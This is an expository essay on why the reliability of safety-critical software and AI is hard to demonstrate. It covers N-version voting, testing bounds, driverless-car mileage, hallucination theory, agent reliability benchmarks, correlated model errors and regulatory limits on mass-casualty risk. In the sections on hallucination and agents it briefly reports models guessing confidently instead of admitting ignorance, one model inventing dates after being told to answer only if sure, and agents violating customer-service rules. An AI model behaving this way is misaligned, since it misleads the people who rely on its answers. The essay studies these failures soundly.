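Hardware engineers make very reliable machines out of less reliable parts by installing three copies of a part and using the majority output. In N-version programming, software engineers do the same with programs that separate teams write from the same specification. Suppose each of three programs has a probability *p* of one in a million of failing on a given input. If the failures are independent, the probability that two or more fail on the same input is about 3*p*², or three in a trillion. Testers could measure each program's failure rate separately, which is feasible, and calculate the failure rate of the combined system.

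In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each one on a million random cases and compared its answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

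Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs should have failed together on about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

The students made some of the same mistakes without talking to one another. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these mistakes.

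Programs can fail together even if their authors have no mistake in common, because some inputs are harder than others. For example, if 1 percent of inputs are so hard that any program has a 10 percent chance of failing on them, and no program fails on the rest, then each program fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. But both fail on 1 percent of the hard inputs (10 percent × 10 percent), which is one input in 10,000 overall, or 100 times as often as independence would predict.

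Testers can't simply check that programs fail independently and then rely on it. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, joint failures would be a thousand times as frequent as the testers thought, yet a 100-year test would most likely reveal none.

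Knight and Leveson had studied one small problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. They were careful to conclude only that voting may improve reliability by less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

AI has made the experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents from several companies. The agents wrote 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. On a million new cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, whereas 115 would be expected if they had failed independently. The failures clustered where the specification was especially hard or ambiguous.

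Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times, about a third as often. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure. More than two-thirds of the possible groups handled all million cases without failing, but by the 3/*n* rule, that result can only support a claim that the failure rate is below about three in a million.

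### Medical decisions are easier to test than flight control

Butler and Finelli's figures are so large because flight-control software handles about ten inputs a second. In an hour it has 36,000 chances to fail, so the probability of failure on each input has to be minute. Someone who tests a slower system needs far fewer inputs. Butler and Finelli worked this out themselves, with the same target of one in a billion for ten hours and a test that takes a tenth of a second per input:

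| How often the system gets an input | Expected time to the first failure in testing |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

They warned that these times were optimistic. Slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and testers also have to check whether each answer is right. Their paper left out slower systems because it was about software that controls machines in real time.

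Many medical decisions belong in the lower half of that table, since a patient may need a new prescription only a few times a year. Suppose people would tolerate one dangerous prescription in 10,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that a program meets this limit, its makers need 30,000 cases without a dangerous answer. The program could write all 30,000 prescriptions in 50 minutes, at a tenth of a second each. If doctors spent ten minutes checking each one, they would need 5,000 hours, or about a month for 30 doctors. For a limit of one in a million, the checking would take about 250 years of one doctor's working time, which is expensive but within a large company's budget.

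So Butler and Finelli's calculation does not rule out testing medical AI well enough. The difficulty is finding out whether an answer was right. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that this kind of statistics is valid only if testers detect every failure. If the doctors notice only a fraction *d* of the dangerous prescriptions, the bound weakens from 3/*n* to 3/(*nd*), so doctors who miss half of them need twice as many cases to reach the same bound. If they consistently miss one kind of error, no number of extra cases will reveal it.

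The overlapping symptoms Gershenson describes could cause this problem if doctors use the same records to check the program's answers. The testers would then have to wait to see what happens to the patients. They can follow thousands of patients at once, so the wait need not be long, but some harms take years to appear, and the developer may have replaced the program by then. Outcomes are also ambiguous, since some patients recover after the wrong drug and others get worse after the right one.

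### How many miles must a driverless car drive?

Driverless cars fall between flight control and prescribing. They make decisions continuously, but people can easily tell when one has crashed. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, American road traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars must travel without killing anyone to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of ordinary traffic. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

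The distance required grows quickly once the test allows for some deaths. Measuring a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which the cars would kill about 96 people. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, testers would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have a good chance of showing it.

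Less serious events are more common, so testing for them takes fewer miles. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries, and the fleet could drive that far in two months. But a car could be excellent at avoiding minor collisions and still make a rare mistake that kills someone, so a low injury rate is only indirect evidence of a low death rate.

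*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a blog post, points out that Kalra and Paddock claimed only that road testing would not be enough by itself. Commentators have read their RAND estimate as proof that nobody can test driverless cars. The post adds that a car ten times better than a human driver would need much less testing. Such a car has about a 74 percent chance of covering the 275 million miles without a death. Testing takes billions of miles when a car is only slightly better than a person, and a mistaken verdict on such a car would also matter less.

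A larger fleet would shorten the test. With 5,000 cars instead of 100, the 275 million miles would take three months and the 11 billion about ten years. But a company with 5,000 cars on public roads has more or less released its product, so the public bears the risk while the evidence is still being collected. Kalra and Paddock accept this to some extent. They recommend pilot studies, in which companies, insurers and government share liability, and regulations that change as evidence comes in. This approach is sensible for a technology that already looks about as safe as what it replaces, but much harder to defend for one that nobody has good reason to trust yet.

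### Adding what engineers already know

All these calculations assume that testers knew nothing about a system before they ran it. In Bayesian statistics, people instead start with a probability based on what they already know and update it as evidence arrives. They may start with too much confidence, but Zhao and colleagues reduce this danger by asking engineers for only a limited statement of belief, then assuming the worst case consistent with it.

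Engineers need fewer test miles if they are already confident that a car is safe. Suppose that, before any road tests, they are 90 percent confident that its death rate is no more than a hundredth of the human rate. The odds that the car is good are then 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the odds must grow by a factor of 2.1. In the worst case, a good car's death rate is exactly a hundredth of the human rate and a bad car is only just worse than a human driver, because those two are the hardest to tell apart. Over *n* miles without a death, the odds then grow by a factor of about *e*^(*n*(*p* − *ε*)), where *p* is the human death rate per mile and *ε* is a hundredth of it. The engineers therefore need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million.

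The saving depends almost entirely on how confident the engineers are at the start. Engineers who are 50 percent confident need about 273 million miles, which saves them almost nothing, while those who are 95 percent confident need no road tests. An earlier version of the work, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), also shows that when the tests go less well, with 43 deaths on record, the cautious method takes 10 to 20 times as many miles as the standard ones.

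The question is then whether anyone has good reason to be 90 percent confident. Zhao and colleagues suggest that engineers could base their confidence on simulations and on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car. If such a subsystem does not use machine learning, engineers can check it by conventional methods. They could then look at how often similar systems, checked in similar ways, turned out to be sound. This approach is reasonable, but the case for the car then rests largely on the parts that are not AI.

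### Records of past use

A company may instead point to a long history of trouble-free use. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a customer who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of 100 million failure-free hours, more than twice the 46 million that the limit requires. They accept this evidence only if the customer can also show that the new use will present the same inputs as the old one, equally often, that the chance of failure stayed constant, and that someone would have noticed any failure.

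They mean "the same" literally. Some software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. That combination might never appear in years of logs and then turn up occasionally in a new setting. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

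AI products rarely meet these conditions. People constantly ask popular chatbots new kinds of questions, and a patient who gets bad advice may never report it. Developers also replace their models often, and one version's record is only indirect evidence about the next. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that every new version of a driverless car's software needs some road testing of its own. A developer could come closer to meeting the conditions by freezing a model and restricting it to one task, such as renewing a fixed list of prescriptions, but would have to forgo improvements while the evidence accumulated.

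### Airliners flew without this evidence

Requiring proof by testing would have kept computers out of airliners' flight controls, because no manufacturer ran its software for billions of hours before passengers boarded. Littlewood quotes the aviation industry's 1992 software guidelines, which set no numerical limit on software errors because no available method could support one. They recommended careful ways of developing software instead. IEC 61508 takes much the same approach. Ladkin and Littlewood note that it sets a numerical target for a safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets it.

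Littlewood saw no evidence that good development practices guarantee such low failure rates. But he accepted that recent airliners had proved as safe as engineers had claimed they would be. Engineers can evidently achieve more reliability than they can demonstrate in advance, though he also cited the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket as a case in which equally competent people were wrong.

Airliners are the best precedent for trusting AI without conclusive tests, but an imperfect one. The engineers who vouched for them could inspect requirements, designs and code that people had written. Zhao and colleagues write that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining such assurance, which makes testing in real use even more important. Regulators of AI would have to rely more on testing than aviation regulators did, even though testing is weakest where the tolerable failure rate is lowest.

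## What does machine learning add to the problem?

Machine learning adds several difficulties, only some of which look permanent. Engineers could vouch for an airliner's software partly because they could compare it with written requirements, which learned programs mostly lack. Learned programs also often have to predict things that their inputs don't determine. Mathematicians have proved limits on what training can achieve, and the newest systems can handle the same request differently from one day to the next.

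### Proofs about neural networks

A trained neural network is an exact formula, so people can prove things about it. Suppose a tiny network decides whether a car should brake. It takes two sensor readings, *a* and *b*, and computes a score of 3*a* − 2*b*. The car brakes if the score is above zero. If *a* is between 0.5 and 0.6 and *b* is between 0.2 and 0.3, the score can't be lower than 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.9. This proves, without testing each pair of readings, that the car will brake for all of them in that range.

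For a bigger network, a verification program works out such ranges layer by layer, and they tend to become too wide to be useful. Suppose two units both output the same number *x*, between 0 and 1, and a third unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges will give it a range of −1 to 1. Exact methods avoid this by splitting the problem into cases. In many networks, each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, which makes two cases per unit. A network with 300 units then has up to 2^300 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good verifiers can skip most of them, but the work still tends to grow quickly with the size of the network.

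Faster computers and better verifiers will help engineers check larger networks, but they won't supply a specification of what a network should do. Proofs about image recognition therefore usually show only that small changes to a particular picture don't change the network's answer. Engineers might take a photograph of a pedestrian, allow every pixel to become up to 1 percent lighter or darker, and prove that the network still answers "pedestrian". The proof covers more pictures than anyone could test, but all of them look almost exactly like the original. It doesn't cover the same pedestrian from behind, because nobody can define in terms of pixels which pictures show a pedestrian, which is largely why engineers use machine learning for this task.

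Engineers can still specify part of a task. They could prove that a learned prescribing program never prescribes more than 400 milligrams of a drug, which would rule out some of the worst errors, though not a permitted dose of the wrong drug. The rest of the specification is missing because of the task rather than the technology, so better AI won't supply it. But nobody has a full specification of a doctor's job either, and medical schools rely on exams and supervised practice instead. The missing specification is a better argument for testing AI thoroughly than for never using it.

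### Errors that no program can avoid

Even a program that learned everything it could from its data would make some errors. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but 70 have a bacterial infection that needs an antibiotic and 30 have a virus. A program that has only the records can't tell these patients apart, so the best it can do is prescribe the antibiotic to all 100 and be wrong for 30. If another 100 patients have records that show whether they need the antibiotic, the lowest possible error rate for all 200 is 15 percent. This minimum is called the *irreducible error*. No method using the same records can go below it, because identical inputs can have different right answers.

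More information about each patient could lower that figure, though records of more patients would not. Suppose a blood test gives a high reading for 60 of the patients with bacteria and 5 of those with a virus. The program can then give the antibiotic to those 65 and withhold it from the other 35. It will be wrong about 15 patients instead of 30, because 5 with a virus will get the antibiotic and 10 with bacteria will not.

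Gershenson and his students ran into the problem with university records, as he recounts in the article that Fast Company Middle East reprinted. They used data on more than half a million people who attended the National Autonomous University of Mexico between 2008 and 2020 to predict who would finish a degree on time. They tried several popular algorithms and one of their own, and the best were right about 80 percent of the time. Many students had the same grades, age, gender and socioeconomic status, yet some finished on time and others didn't. Gershenson adds that a small gain in accuracy might take 100 times as much data, and that a job loss, a death or a pregnancy after the first year could make any forecast wrong.

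Nobody can predict perfectly from these records, because some students with identical records had different outcomes. The highest possible accuracy could still be 82 or 95 percent rather than 80. Calculating it would require counting how many students in each group with identical records finished on time. The 80 percent is also hard to judge without knowing how many students finished on time overall. If 75 percent did, a program that predicted success for everyone would be right 75 percent of the time.

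Franco, Febres and colleagues, including Gershenson, proposed a way to estimate such ceilings in *The Art of Misclassification* (2025). For each case in a dataset, they find the most similar other cases and calculate what share of them belongs to the most common class. The average of these shares is the estimated ceiling. In one artificial example, each case has a score between 0 and 1 that is the exact probability that it belongs to one of two classes. Choosing the more likely class is right 90 percent of the time when the score is 0.9, but only half the time when it is 0.5. If scores are spread evenly over the range, no program can be right more than 75 percent of the time on average. A large neural network did worse on this problem than a small one.

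On real data, treating similar cases as identical is a poor way to estimate the highest accuracy a program can reach. In one dataset, cars are graded by a fixed rule with six attributes, so a program can learn to grade them perfectly, yet the estimated ceiling was well below the accuracy that ordinary programs reached. Programs also beat the estimates for several other datasets. Anyone who claims a ceiling for medical AI should therefore have to show that the patients were indistinguishable, not just similar.

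Overlap between classes makes perfect accuracy impossible for "any classifier", according to *Data organization limits the predictability of binary classification* (2024). That includes a doctor with the same records. The irreducible error stays the same for a fixed set of inputs, but adding a more informative test lowers it.

### Networks that exist but that nobody can compute

Other limits concern training. A network is *stable* if a small change in its input makes only a small change in its output, a property Parnas found lacking in ordinary software. Stability matters in medical imaging, for example, where a program may have to reconstruct a picture of the body from limited, noisy measurements.

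Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, proved that for some problems in scientific computing, good networks exist but no training algorithm can produce them. The problems are well-conditioned, meaning that the right answer does not itself swing wildly when the data change slightly. For any whole number *K* above 2, there are problems with all of these properties:

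- No training algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can compute a network correct to *K* digits with a probability above one half.
- Some algorithm can compute a network correct to *K* − 1 digits, but there is no limit to how much training data it may need.
- Some algorithm can compute a network correct to *K* − 2 digits from a fixed number of examples, however small.

If *K* is 3, one correct digit is easy, two may take any amount of data, and three are out of reach.

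The theorem assumes that the algorithm can get its data to any desired precision but never exactly. To see why this matters, take the much simpler problem of a program that must report whether a number is exactly zero and can read any finite number of its digits. If the program has read 0.000000, the next digit might still be a 1, and this remains true however far it reads.

The University of Cambridge's account of the work opens with the claim that AI "generally suffers from inherent limitations". That is broader than the theorem, which shows that such problems exist but not that diagnosis or driving is among them. A yes-or-no decision may also need only one correct digit. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) gives a related result that is closer to everyday AI. It proves that, for many simple classification problems, if developers fix a network's architecture (the number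 and arrangement of its units) in advance, training will make it either inaccurate or unstable, even though networks that are both accurate and stable exist.

Developers can sometimes avoid a theorem's limits by changing the conditions under which a program runs. In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) consider doing this through quantization, which restricts numbers to a finite set of values. A program can then easily tell whether a number is zero, because there is a smallest number above zero that it can check for.

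### Why language models make false statements

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, first learn to imitate a huge body of text in a stage called pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved a lower limit on how often a model will make false statements after this stage. Their proof extends an earlier result, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), to cover questions and refusals to answer.

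The proof connects producing true statements with recognizing them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. Let *V* be the number of possible valid statements and *E* the number of plausible false ones. To take the quiz with a language model, accept a statement if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/*E*, and reject it otherwise. Then

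model's rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − *V*/*E* − δ.

The quiz can go wrong in two ways. It can accept a false statement, which happens only when the model produces that statement with a probability above 1/*E*. So the share of false statements that it accepts is no larger than the model's chance of producing one of them. It can also reject valid statements that make up some share of the training text. Rejected statements make up nearly the same share of the model's own output, and δ is the gap between the two shares. The valid ones among them have a probability of at most 1/*E* each, or *V*/*E* in all, so the rest of that output is false. Adding the share of false statements accepted to the share of training text rejected gives twice the error rate on the quiz, and rearranging gives the formula.

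Pretraining keeps the gap δ small, because if it were large, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would make the model fit the text better. *V*/*E*, the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, is often small too. For a birthday, there are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is about half a percent.

The limit matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get roughly 20 percent or more of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to a method of Alan Turing's. If 20 of the first 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook are the only ones of their species, there is about a 20 percent chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. The exact theorem subtracts some small terms, which lower the 20 percent to about 18, minus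 δ, with 100 million training examples. The theorem assumes that each fact is random, unrelated to the others and written in only one way, and that the training text contains no mistakes. Mistakes in the text would probably increase the model's error rate.

A model can avoid false statements by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers using a stored list of questions and answers or a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know", so it never makes a false statement. The formula still holds for this program, but δ is large because the program responds "I don't know" far more often than its training text would. So the theorem rules out only a model that both imitates its training text faithfully and never states a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues conclude that these falsehoods are inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining and nothing more.

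Finished chatbots still make things up, and Kalai and colleagues largely blame the tests that developers use to compare them. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They suggest that each question state a required confidence *c* and that a wrong answer lose *c*/(1 − *c*) points. If *c* is 90 percent, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80 percent sure can then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering and zero from declining.

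This part of the problem looks fixable by letting the system decline to answer, but by the definition used so far, a system also fails if it gives no answer when someone needs one. A prescribing program can refer a patient to a doctor instead, but a car can't stop steering at full speed.

### The same request, different results

A system can decline at the right moments only if its confidence predicts well whether it will succeed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this, among other things, in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as searching the web or changing a booking. They were responding to cases like New York City's chatbot for businesses, which gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question.

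They use "reliability" to mean how orderly an agent's failures are, and "accuracy" for something closer to what engineers usually mean by reliability, which is how rarely a system fails. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks scores higher on reliability than one that fails on a random tenth, because people can learn which tasks to keep for themselves. An average success rate doesn't show this difference. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on every attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it has only a 59 percent chance of succeeding all five times.

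They borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures:

| Dimension | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools break down, when data formats or tools change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
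| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a score that combines both |
| Safety | How often the agent keeps to set rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious its violations are |

The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail a fifth of the time, and asked the agents how confident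 they were.

Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of releases, while overall reliability rose a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had already completed, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but rewording a request could still make them fail. Calibration improved noticeably, but on GAIA newer models were mostly worse than older ones at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The safety results were the most encouraging, as recent models broke the rules much less often and rarely seriously, although they still sometimes charged or refunded the wrong amount.

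Agents did become more dependable as their accuracy rose, because higher accuracy means a lower *p*. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures so that accuracy alone would not raise the scores. The ability to tell in advance which answers need checking lagged behind, and that matters a great deal to anyone who plans to check only some of them. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from two sets of tests, one of them with 26 tasks. An AI model judged the safety violations, and the newest agent tested is now about a year old.

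In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that predictability would stop mattering if agents became accurate enough. For high-stakes work without supervision, they put the required accuracy at 99.9 to 99.999 percent, or a *p* between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. They expect going from 99 to 99.9 percent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99, although a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years.

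### How far does fast progress close the gap?

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. On METR's tasks, most of which involve software, the best models had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025, and it has grown quickly since.

Nobody would accept a 50 percent success rate in a safety-critical decision. For a rough idea of the horizon at higher rates, imagine an agent with a time horizon of 24 hours that is equally likely to make a ruinous mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of success halves with every 24 hours of length, so it completes a task of *L* hours with probability (1/2)^(*L*/24). Solving for *L* gives these horizons:

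| Success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 24 hours |
| 80 percent | 7.7 hours |
| 90 percent | 3.6 hours |
| 99 percent | 21 minutes |
| 99.9 percent | 2.1 minutes |
| 99.99 percent | 12 seconds |

Requiring a tenfold lower failure rate shortens an agent's horizon about tenfold. This supports the view that each tenfold cut is as hard as the one before, but the cuts may come quickly. If the horizon grew tenfold in a year, the failure rate on tasks of a given length would fall about tenfold. On one-hour tasks, this imaginary agent's successors would go from about one failure in 35 to one in 350 after a year and one in 35,000 after three. Within another year, they would pass the most demanding threshold that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan named.

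This is a calculation, not a forecast. It doesn't account for agents' ability to notice and repair some of their mistakes. On the other hand, some failures have nothing to do with the length of a task. An agent can fail within seconds because a request is ambiguous or a record fits two illnesses, and such errors keep the failure rate above some minimum, however short the task. A trend in software tasks may also not hold in medicine.

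## Why does the number of people affected matter?

An AI that makes no more errors than the doctors it replaces may still be more dangerous, because its errors can come all at once. Imagine two countries, each with a million patients who each need one medical decision a year. In the first, thousands of doctors make the decisions, and each decision has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. In the second, a single program makes all the decisions. It is normally right, but each year there is a 1 percent chance that something, such as a bad update or a new strain of a disease, makes it misjudge every patient.

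Both countries should expect an average of 10,000 errors a year. The doctors make between 9,700 and 10,300 in nearly every year. The program makes none in 99 years out of 100 and a million in the other, about a hundred times as many as the doctors make in their worst year.

A health service that can correct 10,000 errors spread over a year could not cope with a million. Second opinions would also stop working, because a patient who asked the faulty program again would get the same wrong answer, whereas a second doctor would have a 99 percent chance of being right.

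The shared fault is also much harder to test for. A million correct decisions in a year count as only one trial of whether the fault occurs. The program has a 90 percent chance of getting through its first ten years without an error. By the formula for failure-free runs, ten years without an error would show with 95 percent confidence only that the yearly chance of a shared fault is below 26 percent. Showing that it is below 1 percent would take about 300 years without an error.

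Real cases are less extreme. Programs make scattered errors too, and a fault usually affects one kind of patient rather than everyone. Doctors aren't fully independent, since they learn from the same textbooks, and a mistaken guideline can lead thousands of them into the same error. But some doctors will depart from a guideline that seems wrong for their patient, whereas every copy of a program has the same faults.

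### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one fault makes many copies or parts of a system fail together. Such faults make backups less effective than they would be if each part failed independently. Suppose a hospital ward has two alarms, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both alarms fail together once in a million times. But if power cuts that disable both alarms cause 5 percent of each one's failures, they fail together about 51 times in a million. A third alarm on the same power supply would prevent only about one of those 51 failures, while giving one alarm its own battery would prevent most of the other 50.

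The equivalent for AI would be to have several different models make each decision and go with the majority. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that even programmers who work separately make some of the same ones. Language models from different companies may have even more in common, because they learn from much of the same text.

### Different models, same mistakes

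In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often both models chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If they guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60 percent | 33 percent |
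| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42 percent | 13 percent |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The two best models may therefore be less of a safeguard against each other's mistakes than two mediocre ones, though the best pair will make fewer mistakes in total.

However, random guessing is a weak baseline. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who both got a question wrong would also choose the same wrong answer more often than by chance. A comparison with pairs of doctors would be a better test of whether AI makes the problem worse.

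Shared mistakes also make one model less useful as a check on another, because the checker will approve any error it would have made itself. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right on more than 99 percent.

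At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so all of them were wrong on only 1.6 percent. This suggests that having a lawyer review every question on which the models disagree would work better than having the models vote. The only errors the lawyer wouldn't review would be among that 1.6 percent. But 15 models may disagree on a large share of the questions, and the lawyer would have to answer all of those.

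### When many institutions share one algorithm

A shared algorithm can do harm even when it works as intended. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study two firms that each hire one person from the same candidates, choosing one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does best by using the algorithm, but the two would hire better people overall if both used their own judgment.

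For example, suppose one of ten candidates is outstanding. Each firm would rank that person first 50 percent of the time, and the algorithm would do so 70 percent of the time. When a ranking doesn't put the outstanding candidate first, that person is equally likely to be in any of the other nine places.

If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the outstanding candidate about 73 percent of the time. The algorithm's first choice is right 70 percent of the time, and the second firm adds only 3 points because, when that choice is wrong, it takes the next name on the same list. If both firms use their own judgment, the chance rises to 75 percent because the second firm assesses the candidates independently. But neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm alone, since its chance of getting the best candidate would fall from 37 to 33 percent.

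The loss in this example is small, and an algorithm that was right 75 percent of the time would do better than the two firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can get in a related model of hiring and finds no serious risk to overall welfare.

Raghavan now thinks critics have exaggerated the dangers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) respond to the common worry that anyone rejected by a shared algorithm will be shut out everywhere. They argue that if there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will go without a job whether the firms share one algorithm or use 90 different ones. They accept that a shared algorithm loses the varied information that different algorithms would provide. A developer could in principle recover it by combining all the algorithms into one, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure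 that this is practical.

The point about jobs does not apply to medicine. When an employer rejects one applicant, another gets the offer, but a wrong diagnosis for one patient doesn't give anyone else a right one. A shared program that misdiagnoses a thousand people therefore adds a thousand errors.

### How regulators treat accidents with many deaths

Regulators of dangerous industries have had to decide how to compare one large accident with many small ones. They usually start with a limit on the risk to each person. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, puts the limit at a one in 10,000 chance of death per year for members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society.

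A limit on the risk to each person doesn't account for how many people bear that risk. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an engineering textbook, describes a car with a one in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical failure. If the maker sells 1,000 of these cars, one death should occur about every 100 years. If it sells 10 million, there will be about 100 deaths a year, even though the risk from each car is the same.

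Those 100 deaths would happen separately, but HSE has a further criterion for accidents that kill many people together. It considers such an accident intolerable if it kills 50 or more people and its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. HSE based this figure on the chemical and fuel plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It treats the criterion as a guideline for major industrial sites and warns that it may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

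The Dutch rule for industrial sites was stricter. For an accident that kills *N* or more people, the highest tolerable frequency was one in 1,000 per year divided by *N*². If *N* was ten times larger, the limit was therefore a hundred times lower. A risk-neutral rule would divide by *N* instead, making the limit only ten times lower.

| Deaths in one accident | Dutch rule, per year | Risk-neutral rule, per year |
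|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |

For 50 deaths, the Dutch figure is one in 2.5 million, which is 500 times stricter than the British one. But it was a reference value that left local officials some discretion, never a hard legal limit, as Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's guide for those officials, *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), explains. Dutch law stopped prescribing the calculation in January 2024, partly because officials and residents found it hard to relate to, and introduced zones around each site for fire, explosion and toxic clouds. Officials must still consider the chance of an accident that kills ten or more people, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020).

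Neither country wrote these figures for software, but suppose a rule like the Dutch one applied to a prescribing program with a million patients. If a shared fault in the program would kill 1,000 of them, regulators would tolerate that fault no more than once in a billion years, and no amount of testing could show that a program was that safe.

### Should large accidents count for more?

Some economists and statisticians think regulators should not give large accidents this extra weight. Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that criteria that do this are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They want regulators to minimize the average harm from accidents instead.

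Two imaginary factories illustrate the objection. On average, the first has an accident that kills one neighbor every 2,000 years, and the second has one that kills 100 neighbors every 5 million years. The first factory passes the Dutch rule and the second fails, although the first kills 25 times as many people on average. The second could also pass if its owner split it into two smaller sites, each with half the chance of an equally deadly accident, but the split would make nobody safer.

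There is only weak evidence that the public is especially averse to catastrophes, although defenders of giving them extra weight often appeal to public feeling. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies of how people choose between risks with the same average loss and found more evidence against such an aversion than for it.

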